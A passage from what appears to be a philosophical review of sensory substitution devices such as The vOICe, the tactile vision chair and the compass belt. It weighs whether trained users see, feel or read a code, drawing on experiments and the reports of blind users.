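| My movements control a musical instrument | Movement, object | 5.8 | 4.8 |
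| Sensors turn the positions of my head and hand into sound | Movement | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| The experimenter changes the sound as I move | Movement | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| An object in front of me makes sounds unrelated to my movements | Object | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| A computer plays random sounds | None | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The control group rated the random computer highest both times, at 7.0 and then 8.4, so people could tell whether their movements mattered. But at first the other groups slightly preferred an explanation that involved no object. The cardboard made the largest difference to the students who could not touch the cube. Their rating of the true explanation rose from 5.4 to 7.8, and their rating of the sensors fell from 6.4 to 3.7. The cardboard made no difference to how strongly the students holding the ball inferred an object in space, presumably because they already knew where the ball was.

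Auvray and colleagues conclude that users must notice how the sound depends on their own movements to form the idea of a distant object, but that this is not enough. Without an obstacle, each head position has its own sound, as if the head were playing an instrument. With the cardboard, the same silence can come from turning away or from the cardboard blocking the object, and blocking makes sense only if there is space between the user and the object.

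This gives the sensorimotor theory some support, since disappearing behind an obstacle is one of the rules of sight, and adding that rule brought people closer to the truth. But the students were rating explanations of sounds, which they evidently still heard, and a high rating shows that they thought an explanation likely. Anyone who finds that a sheet in front of the face stops the sound can work out that something on the head needs a clear view. The experiment measures what people come to believe about a device in their first half-hour or so with it, not whether the quality of their experience changed.

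Siegle and Warren (2010) reduced the equipment to a single light sensor on the index finger and one vibrating motor on the back. The motor ran when the finger pointed at a light and stopped when it did not. Briscoe describes the task, which was to sweep the arm back and forth and judge how far away the light was on a track 193 cm long. The buzz carries no picture and no distance, but combined with a sense of where the arm is pointing it is enough for triangulation. Suppose the light is straight ahead of the finger. If the hand moves 30 cm to one side, the finger has to turn back by an angle *φ* to find the light again, where

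tan *φ* = 30/*d*

and *d* is the distance in centimetres. For a light 100 cm away the angle is about 17 degrees, and for one 190 cm away it is about 9.

Siegle (2007) had described a device of this kind on a poster about tests with 31 sighted people, and asked whether users perceive the distant object or work out that it is there from what they feel. Deroy and Auvray report that in the 2010 study, participants told to attend to the vibration did less well than those told to attend to the light. If people had been consciously working out the distance from the vibration, attending to it should have helped. So the result is evidence against slow, deliberate inference, but it leaves room for the quick, automatic kind that Prinz has in mind.

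Briscoe explains why controlling the camera should matter. A buzz on the back usually comes from something touching the back, and the brain starts by assuming this. But things that touch the back do not usually slide across it when a person turns a camera, so controlling the camera gives the brain a reason to look for another cause. Control also lets the brain keep track of where the camera is pointing, and without that information the picture cannot show where anything is in relation to the body. If this is right, a passive user with some other reliable source of information about the camera's position could also attribute the signal to distant objects, which the sensorimotor theory would not predict.

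Briscoe's explanation fits several views of the resulting experience. He says the possible results of training include touch that extends to distant objects, restored sight, a new sense, mental images and fast inferences. In any of these cases, the brain could change its guess about what causes a buzz.

### Losing awareness of the skin

Guarniero's remark that he became less and less aware of the pins could mean that the buzzing sensation had stopped, in which case his experience had lost its tactile quality. It could also mean that he had stopped attending to the buzzing while its tactile quality remained, as someone absorbed in a book stops noticing the feel of a shirt.

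Deroy and Auvray lean towards the first reading for The vOICe. They say that trained users no longer perceive the sounds when they perceive shapes, unless they make a special effort to listen. They also acknowledge the second reading and think people have underrated it. That exception gives the second reading some support, and so does one user's account, which Auvray and colleagues mention. After training, she perceived objects in three-dimensional space through the sounds, and she could also tell the device's sounds apart from other sounds, which would be hard to do without hearing them.

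None of this proves that the sensation was there while nobody attended to it. Asking people to attend to their backs may bring back a feeling that had stopped, much as opening a refrigerator to check whether the light is on turns it on. *The co-constitution of the self and the world*, a 2014 paper, describes the tactile sensations as "forgotten", which could mean either that they went unnoticed or that they stopped.

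Defenders of the deference view have a reasonable reply. A person who stops noticing a shirt doesn't start to perceive something else in its place, but the user of the chair stops noticing the buzz and starts to perceive an object, and attention alone does not explain that change. They can add that it doesn't matter if the buzz returns when the user looks for it. In ordinary sight, light falls on the retina, yet people perceive a tree and not a stimulated eye, and they can still notice glare when it is strong enough. Deroy and Auvray cite Noë himself for the idea that the sensations remain but get less attention, so the deference view does not require them to vanish.

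But in many activities that plainly involve touch, people stop noticing a sensation and perceive an object instead. In Martin and Le Corre's example, someone writing with a pen feels the texture of the paper at the tip, without any change of sense. Both views therefore predict the experience of a user who has fully externalised the signal. A report of a quality that touch cannot have would favour deference, and some blind trainees have said that the touch faded as lights appeared. Guarniero's report and the Paris students' ratings contain nothing of this kind.

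### Signals that no human sense carries

The dominance view makes its clearest predictions about augmentation. Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist who sends infrared signals to the touch cortex of rats, discussed augmentation in a comment on the online symposium about Martin and Le Corre's paper. He asked what the deference view could say about such a signal when there is "nothing to defer to". He also thought it unlikely that the rats had acquired a new sense, because he could just as well have sent them the level of radioactivity or the number of left-handed people in the room, and it would be odd if each brought its own quality of experience.

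This is a good argument against the idea that new information is enough for a new quality. It works less well against Hurley and Noë, who hold that the character of experience depends on how the input changes as the perceiver moves. The direction of north relative to a rat's head changes as the rat turns its head, while the number of left-handed people in the room does not. They could say that this pattern of change gives the experience its character, whether or not any existing sense already has the same pattern.

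By Keeley's test, the compass belt does not give its wearer a magnetic sense. The wearer can respond to the direction of north, but the skin of the waist is not an organ for detecting it, just as the person with the battery has no organ for detecting electricity. The same holds for a magnet in the fingertip. The test does not settle how north or a magnetic field feels.

On the dominance view, the device's signal still feels like vibration on the waist or a tug in the finger, however long the wearer trains. The view allows that wearers might stop noticing the motors, know at once which way north is, or place the source of the signal far outside their bodies. They might even describe the buzz as unlike any they had felt before.

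On this view, a tactile device cannot give its user an experience that differs from touch in the way sound does. The view also implies that if some people receive a north signal through headphones and others through a belt, their experiences will remain as different as hearing and touch. If the quality instead came from how the signal changes as the wearer turns, the two experiences should grow more alike with practice.

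## The view that the experience is mixed or belongs to no existing sense

Even if users of the chair do not come to see, their experience need not stay tactile. The philosopher Mirko Farina makes this point against Block and Prinz in *Neither Touch nor Vision* (2013). He also objects that they relied on reports from users of the tongue display, few of whom had then trained for more than eight hours. This is a fair objection to the reports, but it doesn't affect Prinz's everyday examples.

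Several writers reject the choice between the two senses but disagree about what the experience is instead. Some describe a new ability or a new sense, while others describe an experience of space alone or a mixture of two familiar senses. On most of these accounts, users would not have a quality of experience that no human has had before.

### Extended abilities and new senses

In 2009 Auvray and the philosopher Erik Myin suggested that a device extends its user's perception instead of replacing one sense with another. They compared the devices to pen and paper and to calculators, which let people do things they could not do unaided. The comparison makes a good case that the devices give users new abilities. It gives less support to Auvray and Myin's view that experience changes too, because a person doing long division on paper still sees ordinary marks.

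Deroy and Auvray later refined the idea. According to Farina, they hold that skilled use draws on existing senses without matching any of them, and amounts to a new set of automatic recognition abilities. This too is mainly a claim about ability, and in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* they compare acquiring these abilities to learning to read.

Farina's main evidence that the experience fits neither sense is an experiment that Auvray, Hanneton and O'Regan published in 2007. They trained six blindfolded sighted people with The vOICe for about 15 hours, testing how well they could locate objects, recognise them and tell apart different versions of the same object. They then asked the participants which sense they would compare the experience to. For five of the six, it fitted neither sight nor hearing in any simple way. Participants tended to compare locating an object to sight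 or to a new sense. One said that it felt visual when he was locating an object and auditory when he was recognising its shape.

Farina acknowledges that the participants may have been switching between two kinds of experience, not blending them, but argues that the overall experience would still combine the two senses. That does not follow, because someone who watches a kettle and then listens for it uses two senses in turn without having a third kind of experience. The question participants were asked was also imprecise. People usually find distant things by sight, so participants could compare the task to seeing while the tones still sounded like tones.

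Farina goes further than Auvray and Myin and proposes that a new sense emerges in practised users. He draws on the philosopher Fiona Macpherson, who wrote that if users have experiences with both vision-like and touch-like features, "perhaps they have a sense that ordinary humans do not". But a new combination of familiar features could count as a sense of its own without containing any new quality, and Farina describes the result as only "partially new".

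### Experience of space alone

On Martin and Le Corre's Metamodal Spatial View, a trained user experiences shapes and positions at a distance, but this experience is not visual, tactile or auditory, and it does not belong to a new sense. The spatial information is metamodal, meaning that any sense could in principle supply it.

Martin and Le Corre therefore have to show that what users perceive is not specifically visual. Occlusion, where one thing hides part of another, is a hard case because it seems to depend on opacity. They imagine a user panning a camera along a stick that passes behind a glass. The skin receives one pattern for the exposed part of the stick, a different one when the camera reaches the glass, and then the first pattern again. They believe the user would feel a single stick continuing behind the glass. Similarly, a tone can seem to continue through a burst of noise.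 Nobody ran the stick experiment, but the trainees of 1970 learned to describe partly hidden objects on a table.

They make a similar argument about the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal horizontal bars lie across a pair of converging lines and the upper bar looks longer. In 2005 Laurent Renier and colleagues presented the figure through the PSVA, another device that turns pictures into sound. Blindfolded sighted people experienced the illusion, though less strongly than people who looked at the figure. Nine people blind from birth or infancy did not. Renier's group took the sighted people's results as a sign that perception with the device is visual.

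Martin and Le Corre reply that the illusion also occurs in touch, including for people blind from an early age. If so, the blind participants should have experienced it through the device as well. Martin and Le Corre suggest, plausibly, that they did not because they were unused to flat pictures that represent depth, and some of them did say that the figure reminded them of a trestle supporting a table. But Renier's group thought that the sighted participants had visualised the figure from its sounds, and people can visualise a thing while perceiving only sound. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the device's signal itself feels.

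The positive part of the spatial view is that distance has a feel of its own. Martin and Le Corre say that if you see your phone across the room and also hear it ring, the experience of its distance is the same in both cases, though one comes with colours and the other with sounds. The feel of distance is easier to notice with a device. A critic can answer that you see and hear the phone in the same place, and that this explains the example without any shared feeling.

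An older difficulty comes from George Berkeley, who denied in 1710 that anyone can conceive of a shape without some other quality, such as colour, to fill it. The stick behind the glass suggests a reply, since people can be aware of its hidden stretch as present and straight although that stretch shows them no colour and gives them no sensation. But the hidden stretch is only a gap between two parts that do have such qualities, whereas on the spatial view everything the user perceives would have to lack them.

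Some blind users report flashes of light or colour, which a purely spatial experience should not contain. Martin and Le Corre treat the flashes as side effects in people who used to see or still see a little. Years of sight have linked shape with brightness in their brains, so working out the direction of a line can set off a flash, but the flash carries no information about the line's brightness.

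Le Corre said more about the stimulated sense in the online *Symposium on Martin & Le Corre, "Sensory Substitution Is Substitution"*, after Thomson, whose rats received infrared signals in their touch cortex, asked what kind of experience such signals would bring. Le Corre agreed that the rats were unlikely to have a new sense, since they can already perceive things at a distance, for instance by smell. He added that there is no such thing as a sense of space, but he was willing to say that the rats have spatial experiences "associated with or caused by tactile sensations in the background".

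This concedes a good deal, because Martin and Le Corre's paper relied on reports that trained users no longer feel the stimulation, and held that touch only causes the spatial experience. If the tactile sensation is still there in the background, the user is much like the one Humphrey described, who feels a buzz and perceives a mug. Le Corre says the main remaining difference is that he does not have to show that a tactile experience can be of something distant. The two sides may then disagree more about how to classify the perception of the mug than about what the user experiences. Le Corre's reply also assumes that the rats experience something as distant. If a signal did not indicate a place, as with Thomson's count of left-handed people, the spatial view would give no reason to expect any experience beyond touch.

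Another commenter in the symposium, Assaf Weksler, asked how a brain area could use a signal it had not evolved to handle. He had in mind an area that normally responds to the shapes of things people see or feel, and also responds when they use The vOICe. Users may learn to associate the sounds with shapes they know from sight or touch. But if someone who associates a bell with chocolate wants chocolate on hearing it, that does not mean the brain mechanism for taste also handles sound.

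Martin and Le Corre replied that the senses share a "spatial signature", a common format for spatial information, though they did not claim to know how the brain does this. A common format would explain how users get spatial information from the signal, but so would association. Association would count against their view, because a sound that called up a shape known from sight might also call up its visual quality.

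On the spatial view, the experience has very little new in it. Anyone who sees or hears already has the feel of distance, if there is one, and training with a device would only remove the qualities that usually accompany it. Users might find the result strange because those qualities were missing.

### Acquired synaesthesia

Synaesthesia is a rare condition in which a stimulus involuntarily produces an additional experience of another kind. *Seeing sounds and tingling tongues*, an early paper connecting the condition with sensory substitution, gives the example of someone who hears the word "Monday" and also sees the colour red. Psychologists call the word the inducer and the red the concurrent. Jamie Ward and Thomas Wright proposed in 2012 that trained use of a device is an acquired form of synaesthesia. For a user of The vOICe, the tones would be the inducer and a visual image the concurrent,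 so the experience would belong to both hearing and vision.

The proposal draws on reports from two long-term users of The vOICe, PF and CC, which Ward and Meijer published in 2010. PF had lost her sight at 21 and CC at 33. Both said they saw sounds even when not wearing the device. PF had expected her images to vary with her mood and surroundings, but found they did not.

Farina adopts this explanation too, though it fits badly with his claim that users acquire a new sense. Someone who sees red on hearing "Monday" experiences two familiar qualities with an unusual link between them, and nobody would say they have an extra sense.

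Kirsch, Job and Auvray (2020), in *Mixing up the Senses*, conclude that substitution "does not fulfil the essential criteria that characterise synaesthesia" and that researchers should abandon the comparison. Researchers disagree about which criteria are essential. *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* reports broad agreement that synaesthetic experiences are specific, consistent and automatic. Synaesthetes also nearly always report that the experiences run in one direction only, and they do not usually mistake them for properties of the world. Farina uses a list by the neuroscientists Richard Cytowic and David Eagleman, which adds that the experiences are memorable, emotionally charged and spatially extended. The table compares these features with what is known about trained use of The vOICe.

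| Feature of synaesthesia | Does trained use of The vOICe share it? |
|---|---|
| The extra experience accompanies the usual one | Doubtful: some trained users say they no longer notice the sounds |
| A particular trigger brings a particular experience | Yes: the code gives each picture its own sound |
| The pairing stays the same over time | Yes by PF's account, but the code is fixed anyway |
| The experience is automatic | Perhaps with long practice, since PF and CC see sounds without the device |
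| It runs one way: "Monday" brings red, but red does not bring "Monday" | Unclear: someone who knows the code can also work out how a picture would sound |
| People do not take it for a property of the world | No: users take the shape to be in front of them, and it is |
| It is memorable | Farina says yes, because users learn the code, but people also learn Morse |
| It is emotionally charged | Not normally, though Farina notes that some synaesthesia is not either |
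| It is spatially extended | Yes: users can say where things are |

The most important difference between synaesthesia and device use is whether the person perceives properties of the world. A synaesthete who sees a black letter A as red does not think that the ink is red, whereas a device user who perceives a mug can pick it up.

Consistent answers are also weaker evidence here than they are in synaesthesia. In 1993 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave synaesthetes a surprise retest after a year, and 92 percent of their answers matched their earlier ones. Other people, who were retested after only a week and knew the retest was coming, matched 38 percent. The synaesthetes' score is impressive because no rule connects the word "Monday" with red. Users of The vOICe have learned a rule, and anyone who knows it should answer consistently.

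Researchers can test automaticity. *Synesthesia*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a synaesthetic version of the Stroop task in which people respond to coloured letters. Synaesthetes respond faster when a letter's colour matches the one they experience than when it conflicts, and other people show no difference. A sighted trainee could take a similar test by judging one picture while hearing the device's sound for another. A delay would show that the trainee could not ignore the sound's meaning, but it would not show that the meaning came with a visual quality.

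Ward and Wright could reply that the longer lists describe synaesthesia as it develops naturally. *The Emergence of Synaesthesia in a Neuronal Network Model*, which Ward co-wrote, gives a shorter list, on which the experience is automatic, resembles a percept and is elicited by particular stimuli. *Defining (trained) grapheme-color synesthesia* quotes similar conditions that Rothen and Meier set for synaesthesia acquired through training, including that the experience must occur the great majority of times the trigger appears and continue over an extended period. Neither list excludes a taught code or an accurate experience, so PF and CC might qualify. But calling their experience synaesthesia on these shorter lists does little to explain it, because critics of the deference view doubt that it resembles a percept.

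A more modest version of the proposal looks better. The vOICe conveys only shades of grey, yet PF reported colours, and only for objects she already knew. The shapes she perceives come from the camera, but the colours don't, much as the red of "Monday" doesn't come from the word itself. Martin and Le Corre accept that a device may occasionally cause illusory experiences of this kind, though they suspect that PF was imagining colours she remembered. The evidence is limited either way. Farina admits that it comes from two people, both long-term collaborators of Meijer, who invented the device and co-wrote the study.

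If Ward and Wright are right, PF and CC acquired a new link between hearing and sight, but the auditory and visual qualities it connects were ones they had known before they went blind.

### Novel or multisensory

Auvray wrote in 2025 that a consensus had begun to form that device users have "a novel or a complex multisensory experience". She co-wrote two of the three works she cites for this, but others have moved in the same direction. In 2005 Renier's group called perception with the PSVA visual, and in a later paper Renier credited the devices with contributing to "the emergence of a new form of perception". These writers all claim that the experience does not simply match either the sense the device stimulates or the one it replaces. That claim fits both a novel experience and a complex multisensory one, which are very different.

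A complex experience can consist entirely of familiar qualities. Much of a strawberry's flavour is smell, as people find when they pinch their noses, but it seems to be a single thing in the mouth. Someone who had only ever had the smell and the sweetness separately would find the flavour new, though they would already know the qualities that make it up. A new elementary quality is not made up of familiar ones, so someone who had seen only greys could not arrive at red by combining them, or imagine it in advance. If a device's users have experiences that mix hearing with sight, it gives them at most a new combination of familiar qualities.

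The evidence Auvray cites does not show whether users have a mixed experience or a new one. In a 2021 study by Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues, the experience of people trained with a device partly resembled hearing and partly vision. That could be a mixture of the two, or a new quality that is a little like each. The experience could also sound like tones throughout and resemble seeing only in telling people where things are, which Block and Prinz would accept. *Disambiguating the Perceptual Assumption*, a chapter on how to classify the use of these devices, distinguishes the claim that using a device is like a known sense from the claim that it is a sense in its own right. Evidence that it differs from both sight and hearing counts against the first claim but does not establish the second.

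The compass belt could also produce a mixed experience, if the touch of its vibration combined with something like the ordinary feeling of facing a particular way. A wearer who came to feel the vibration and their heading as one thing would have a new mixture of familiar qualities.

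## The view that users learn to read a code

In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, Deroy and Auvray argue that using The vOICe is more like reading Braille than like seeing or hearing. Braille gives readers access by touch to words that other people see on a page, but nobody thinks that Braille readers come to see print. On Deroy and Auvray's account, the devices likewise let people "read" the world but not "see" it.

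They argue against what they call the perceptual assumption, that using a device is equivalent to perceiving through a sense. They think researchers picture a sense as a single dedicated channel, in which one kind of stimulus acts on one kind of receptor and makes the perceiver aware of one kind of thing. Researchers who focus on the distant shapes the user learns about call the result sight, while those who focus on the response of the skin or ear call it touch or hearing. So the deference and dominance views disagree about which sense is involved but share the same picture of what a sense is.

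Deroy and Auvray say that this has produced a confirmation bias, with researchers designing experiments around the assumption and passing over results that fit it badly. For instance, the engineers who built the PSVA gave the centre of its picture more detail to imitate the eye. Questionnaires are another example, because participants may answer by guessing what the experimenter expects. Auvray and her colleagues had themselves used one to ask trainees which sense the experience resembled.

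The charge applies better to later enthusiasts than to the people who built the first devices. White and colleagues reported the blind users' slower times alongside those of sighted people. Bach-y-Rita told Discover (1993) that taking a minute to recognise a face was fine in a laboratory but no use in a real environment. In a 1994 press article that The vOICe reproduces, he gave the time as "a minute or two" for one face on a white background.

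### A second route to familiar things

Children understand speech before they can read. A child who hears "dog" knows what it means, and learning to read gives her a second route to that meaning, through sight. This route depends on the first, because alphabets preserve the sound structure of speech and she learns to read by matching marks to sounds and words she already knows. She can then sound out a word she has never seen written. Her eyes have gained no new receptors, and she could already see black shapes on paper, but now she can get meanings from them.

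Psychologists usually use "dual-route" to mean that readers can get from print to a word in two ways, by sounding out its letters or by recognising it whole. Deroy and Auvray use the idea more broadly, for a route from print built onto the route from speech. They still distinguish letters from whole words, but as two levels at which a device user can work.

| | Reading | Using The vOICe |
|---|---|---|
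| What the learner can already do | Recognise spoken words and know what they mean | Recognise objects and know what they are |
| The code | Letters stand for speech sounds | Pitch, timing and loudness stand for height, left-right position and brightness |
| The learned route | From print to known words | From tones to known shapes and objects |
| Small units | Letters | Lines and edges |
| Large units | Whole words | The overall sound of a plant or a bottle |
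| What remains when the skill fails | Mere shapes | Mere noise |

The second column is ambiguous about the existing route. Deroy and Auvray say at one point that it runs from sounds to objects and places, as when someone hears a jingle and thinks of keys. Elsewhere they say that the device's sound patterns recode visual shapes as letters recode speech, which would make sight the existing route. The second version matches reading better, because in reading the old and new routes start from different senses. However, it needs adjusting for people blind from birth, who know shapes mainly through touch.

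Deroy and Auvray accept that their comparison applies best to devices like The vOICe, because the chair copies shapes onto the skin, so its users have little code to learn.

### Training, speed and the number of objects

Their first piece of evidence is the training. Users need about eight hours to become reasonably proficient with the tongue display, and instructors usually explain the code in words, which nobody does for an infant learning to see. The training also draws on what people already know. Someone who learns to pick out a right angle through The vOICe already knew what a right angle was, and learns to judge that a certain pattern of sound indicates one.

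Deroy and Auvray also cite a 2008 study by Kim and Zatorre, in which trained users identified new objects faster if the objects belonged to a category from their training. They take this to mean that knowledge of categories helps. It may, but plants, for example, tend to have similar outlines and so sound similar through the device, which could explain part of the advantage. As Deroy and Auvray point out in their other paper, the result does show that users aren't just memorising which sound goes with which object, because then a new plant would take as long to learn as the first one.

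A defender of the perceptual assumption can reply that ordinary senses need learning too. The best evidence comes from people born with cataracts that were removed years later. In *Sensory Substitution and Augmentation Workshop Report*, Connolly, Acosta Navas and colleagues describe how the neuroscientist Amir Amedi used Pawan Sinha's work with such patients to compare them with people trained on The vOICe. At first the patients cannot match what they see to what they feel, though they learn to do so quickly. Even several months after surgery, they cannot tell whether they are looking at one object or several (visual parsing). Trainees with The vOICe can do this after 70 hours. If an ability that has to be learned could not be perception, the patients' new eyesight would not be perception either.

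At the same workshop, the philosopher Mohan Matthen pointed out that cataract patients have no trouble locating what they see, whereas device users have to learn that the signal comes from something out in space. Deroy and Auvray accept that infants' senses develop, and they emphasize explicit teaching. But they also accept that some people improve with a device without being taught the code, and compare these people to children who work out a little reading before their first lesson. If the analogy with reading fits both taught and untaught learning, the amount of teaching that users get is not much evidence for it.

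The other evidence is about performance. Deroy and Auvray say that using a device is slower, less accurate, less automatic and more effortful than using either the sense it stimulates or the one it replaces. Sighted people can keep track of several moving things at once, but nobody had shown that device users could track or identify more than one. Many engineers expect better hardware to close the gap, but Deroy and Auvray suspect that it won't, because part of the limitation comes from having to learn a translation code.

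This inference looks doubtful. The vOICe takes one second to scan a scene, so its users would be slow to follow moving objects however their brains handled the sound. The skin picks up much less spatial detail than the eye, whether or not there is a code to learn. And skilled readers, who did learn a code, read several words a second with no feeling of effort. If using a device is like learning to read, it should be slow and laborious at first and become faster and easier with practice. Deroy and Auvray can answer that even fluent readers take in only a few letters at a time, which would limit how much of a scene a user can decode at once. That is a reason to expect a limit on the number of objects, but not on speed or ease.

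They also propose some tests:

- Readers often take "jugde" for "judge". Experienced users of The vOICe should likewise fail to notice a small reversal in the sound of a familiar object.
- Novice readers go back to single letters when a word is long or unfamiliar. Users should go back to working out a scene feature by feature when it is new or complex.
- Even small children tend to match higher sounds with brighter things. A device that relies on one such match should need less teaching than a device whose code seems arbitrary.

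These are sensible experiments, but the first two would not distinguish reading from perceiving, because people also overlook small changes in things they see every day and study a confusing picture piece by piece.

Jennifer Corns points out in *Disambiguating the Perceptual Assumption* that the assumption may claim only that using a device is a perceptual process. Slow recognition of one object at a time is good evidence that using a device is unlike ordinary sight, but it is little evidence against this weaker claim, since seeing through fog is also slow and is still perceiving. At the workshop, Corns added that someone faced with these differences could keep the assumption by changing their idea of what perception is. Esenkaya and Proulx (2017), in *Crossmodal processing and sensory substitution*, partly support this approach by arguing that work on the devices may show perception and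 cognition to be continuous. If so, device use could fall somewhere between reading and seeing, and classifying it would not settle what it feels like.

### Faces recognised without feeling

Deroy and Auvray also object to the perceptual assumption because shapes perceived through a device do not bring the pleasure or pain that the same shapes bring through another sense. This objection goes back to *Seeing With the Brain*, where blind users could make out a centrefold or a partner's face but felt let down. Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues write that the face of a wife or girlfriend produced an unpleasant response because it carried no feeling.

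Charles Lenay and his group discuss the same reports in a 2004 chapter, *Sensory Substitution: Limits and Perspectives*. They say that what Bach-y-Rita called qualia is "cruelly missing", and they define qualia as "the values and the quality of lived experience associated with perceived entities". This definition does not distinguish the value a face has for someone from the way it looks. Lenay's group treat both as features of natural perception that a mere ability to sort things lacks. On that reading, the users' indifference is evidence that their experience lacked some of the quality of natural perception.

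Suarez, Acosta Navas and colleagues argue in *Sensory Substitution and Non-Sensory Feelings* that feelings like familiarity are separate from sensory experience. Their example is Capgras syndrome, in which patients recognise a close relative's face but get no feeling of familiarity from it, and conclude that the relative is an impostor. The face looks the same to them, so the feeling can be missing while the sensory experience remains. If that is right, someone who feels nothing on recognising his wife through a device may be having visual experience, tactile experience or neither.

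People who gain sight late are the most useful comparison. Deroy and Auvray themselves cite reports that people born blind feel nothing about colours or faces, at least at first, after their cataracts are removed. Suarez and colleagues describe the best-known case, a man called S.B., who lost his sight at ten months and regained it through surgery at 52. Within days he could read the time from a clock. But the facial expressions he could recognise carried no emotional message for him, there was no colour he disliked, he preferred to sit in the dark, and sightseeing bored him. Suarez and colleagues warn that such cases are rare and that few of the reports deal with feelings.

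Even so, S.B.'s case seriously weakens the argument that the missing emotion shows device users don't see, because he saw in colour with his own eyes and faces still left him unmoved. Lenay's group similarly conclude from cataract patients that sensory substitution itself is not what prevents the emotional response.

The actual obstacle is less clear. The picture may just have been too coarse to move anybody. Suarez and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, and imagine a device that replaces smell with sight. According to the psychologist Charles Spence's figures, people take in about 40 bits per second through sight and only one through smell, so such a device could pass on everything the nose detects. Its user still seems unlikely to get the pleasure of smelling a rose.

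The pleasure of a rose's scent is hard to separate from the scent itself, so a user who lacked the pleasure might lack it because the sensory quality was missing. But two people can see the same face and only one of them be fond of it, so a user's lack of fondness for a face may not show that a sensory quality is missing. Connolly and colleagues ask whether pleasure is essential to what a sense feels like, and the answer may well differ from sense to sense.

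Lenay's group suggest that the users felt nothing because they used the device alone, among sighted people who did not share their way of perceiving. They think things acquire value through a history shared with others. Bach-y-Rita expected feelings to develop with long use, particularly from infancy. He and his colleagues mention a blind infant who smiled on recognising a toy through a device, and a blind ten-year-old who was enchanted by a flickering candle flame. These reports are encouraging, but the infant may have been pleased at managing to find the toy, and the ten-year-old may have enjoyed the flicker on the skin.

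Some adults do enjoy what they feel or hear. Users of The vOICe describe some of its sounds as beautiful, and wearers of the feelSpace belt report pleasant sensations, but this is pleasure in the signal rather than in the things it represents. Suarez and colleagues propose letting the user mark a scene that ought to please, such as a lilac, so that the device adds a pleasant sound when the scene next appears. They admit that the pleasure might then seem to come from the sound or the user's own choice, and not from the lilac.

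### What reading is like, and what it leaves out

According to the strict code-reading view, a device gives its users no quality of experience beyond those of the raw signal. This seems too strict even for reading. Deroy and Auvray observe that someone who has learned to read sees words as meaningful rather than as coloured shapes, and that the words readily call up sounds. Anyone can notice the difference by comparing a line in their own language with one in a script they don't know.

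It is harder to say that reading has a quality of its own. The letters still look black, and the voice in the reader's head is imagined speech, which the reader could imagine before learning to read. That leaves the experience of understanding, and philosophers disagree about whether it has a distinctive quality beyond the images and words that come with it. Deroy and Auvray leave open whether reading is simply seeing letters.

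If the analogy holds, a practised user of The vOICe hears tones that bring a shape to mind without effort. Any image would come from senses the user had already used. People who remember seeing might picture the shape, while people blind from birth might imagine how it would feel to touch. Deroy and Auvray suspect, as Martin and Le Corre do, that PF's colours came from memory.

Deroy and Auvray's own conclusion is less strict than the analogy suggests. In their other paper, they write that training produces an experience "relevantly different" from both senses, though it can at times remind the user of either. They hold that the new abilities are built on top of the existing senses and do not make up a sixth one, but they leave open that using a device could have a feel of its own.

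Devices that supply information no human sense carries, such as a belt that signals north, are harder for the account to explain, because it treats a device as a second route to information the user can already get. Deroy and Auvray say that a device does not open an independent route to previously inaccessible information. Taken literally, this would make a sense of north impossible. They reply that belt wearers already have a sense of touch and a grasp of how they are oriented in space, and that the belt could not work without these. Saskia Nagel, Peter König and their colleagues, who tested a belt in 2005, concluded that it had changed their wearers' existing perception of space and had not added "a genuinely new modality".

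Deroy and Auvray don't say what the belt should feel like, but their model suggests that wearers could learn to read the buzz as "north is that way", quickly and perhaps automatically, without feeling any quality of north. They already know what north is from maps and the position of the sun. Nearly any signal can be tied in this way to something a person already knows. Someone with a magnet in a fingertip, for example, can learn that a certain tremor means a transformer is near. Success in using a signal therefore doesn't count against the model. The model would face a counterexample if a wearer came to feel north in some way that neither the buzz nor an ordinary sense of direction could explain.

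## Whether blind users see, and whether that needs earlier sight

People who went blind late enough to remember sight are best placed to judge whether using a device is like seeing, and several of them say it is. If people blind from birth said the same after similar training, that would strongly support the deference view. If only people who once saw say so, the device may just be evoking a quality they already knew.

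### People who remember seeing

Ward and Meijer (2010) studied two women, PF and CC, and found that both had detailed visual experiences with The vOICe. These appeared within months of immersive use and kept developing for years. Ward and Meijer thought the experiences probably drew on the women's memories of ordinary sight, such as familiar shapes and perspective, as well as on the sounds.

PF had described the change as it happened, in messages that Meijer posted on The vOICe website with comments from other blind users. He calls them a small selection that does not represent everyone. At first PF noticed only changing patterns of sound, and looking back she did not think she had been seeing then. After a few months she stopped concentrating on the sounds, and shapes began to form into solid objects. In November 2000 she turned back to her kitchen sink after drying her hands and saw that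 the bowl had depth, which reminded her of looking down a well as a child. By 2002 she was reporting light, "very white and clear", that shaded off into black as on an old television.

These reports are unusually detailed, but PF still had a little sight, a grey fog through a slit in her left eye. She was also devoted to the project. In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, Deroy and Auvray point out that Guarniero, as a philosophy student, was hardly a naive participant. They want psychophysical tests, which measure what a person can detect or tell apart, to back up his report, and PF's reports need the same support.

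A few months after CC started using the device, she began to see cars driving up the side of a building, and someone at work thought she was describing perspective. In a flat picture, a road that runs away from the viewer climbs toward the top. If she had been remembering how streets look, the cars would have stayed on the road, so the layout must have come from the device. This doesn't show where its visual look came from. When she later wrote about Moroccan tiles, she said she liked the patterns because they had a repetitive sound, like the chorus of a song.

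Other comments seem to draw mostly on memory. RS had been totally blind for four and a half years when he first tried The vOICe. He turned his camera toward a painting of the Last Supper that had hung in his family for generations, and the picture he had studied as a child came back clearly in his mind's eye. He knew the painting was there, and a beginner could have got little more than its outline from the sound. CD, who used to perceive light, reported a flash of light and the shadow of a sheet of paper after one hour with a teacher.

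*A case study in phenomenology of visual experience with retinal prosthesis* (Maimon, Yizhar and colleagues, 2022) describes GB, a man who could compare a sound device with direct stimulation of the eye. GB was born with low vision and became totally blind at 44 from retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light receptors. He later received an Argus II, an implant whose electrodes stimulate the retina according to the picture from a camera. He then trained with the EyeMusic for about nine months, in two sessions a week of one to three hours each. Like The vOICe, the EyeMusic scans a picture from left to right, but it also gives each colour its own timbre.

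Maimon's group asked GB to say where a trainer was standing or where an object lay on a table. He was right in 16 of 20 trials with the EyeMusic, 14 of 28 with the implant and 22 of 27 with both. Guessing would have been right roughly a third of the time. GB did not want to take part in a controlled study, so the tests were informal and took place in his living room. Maimon and colleagues use them only to corroborate what he said he could do.

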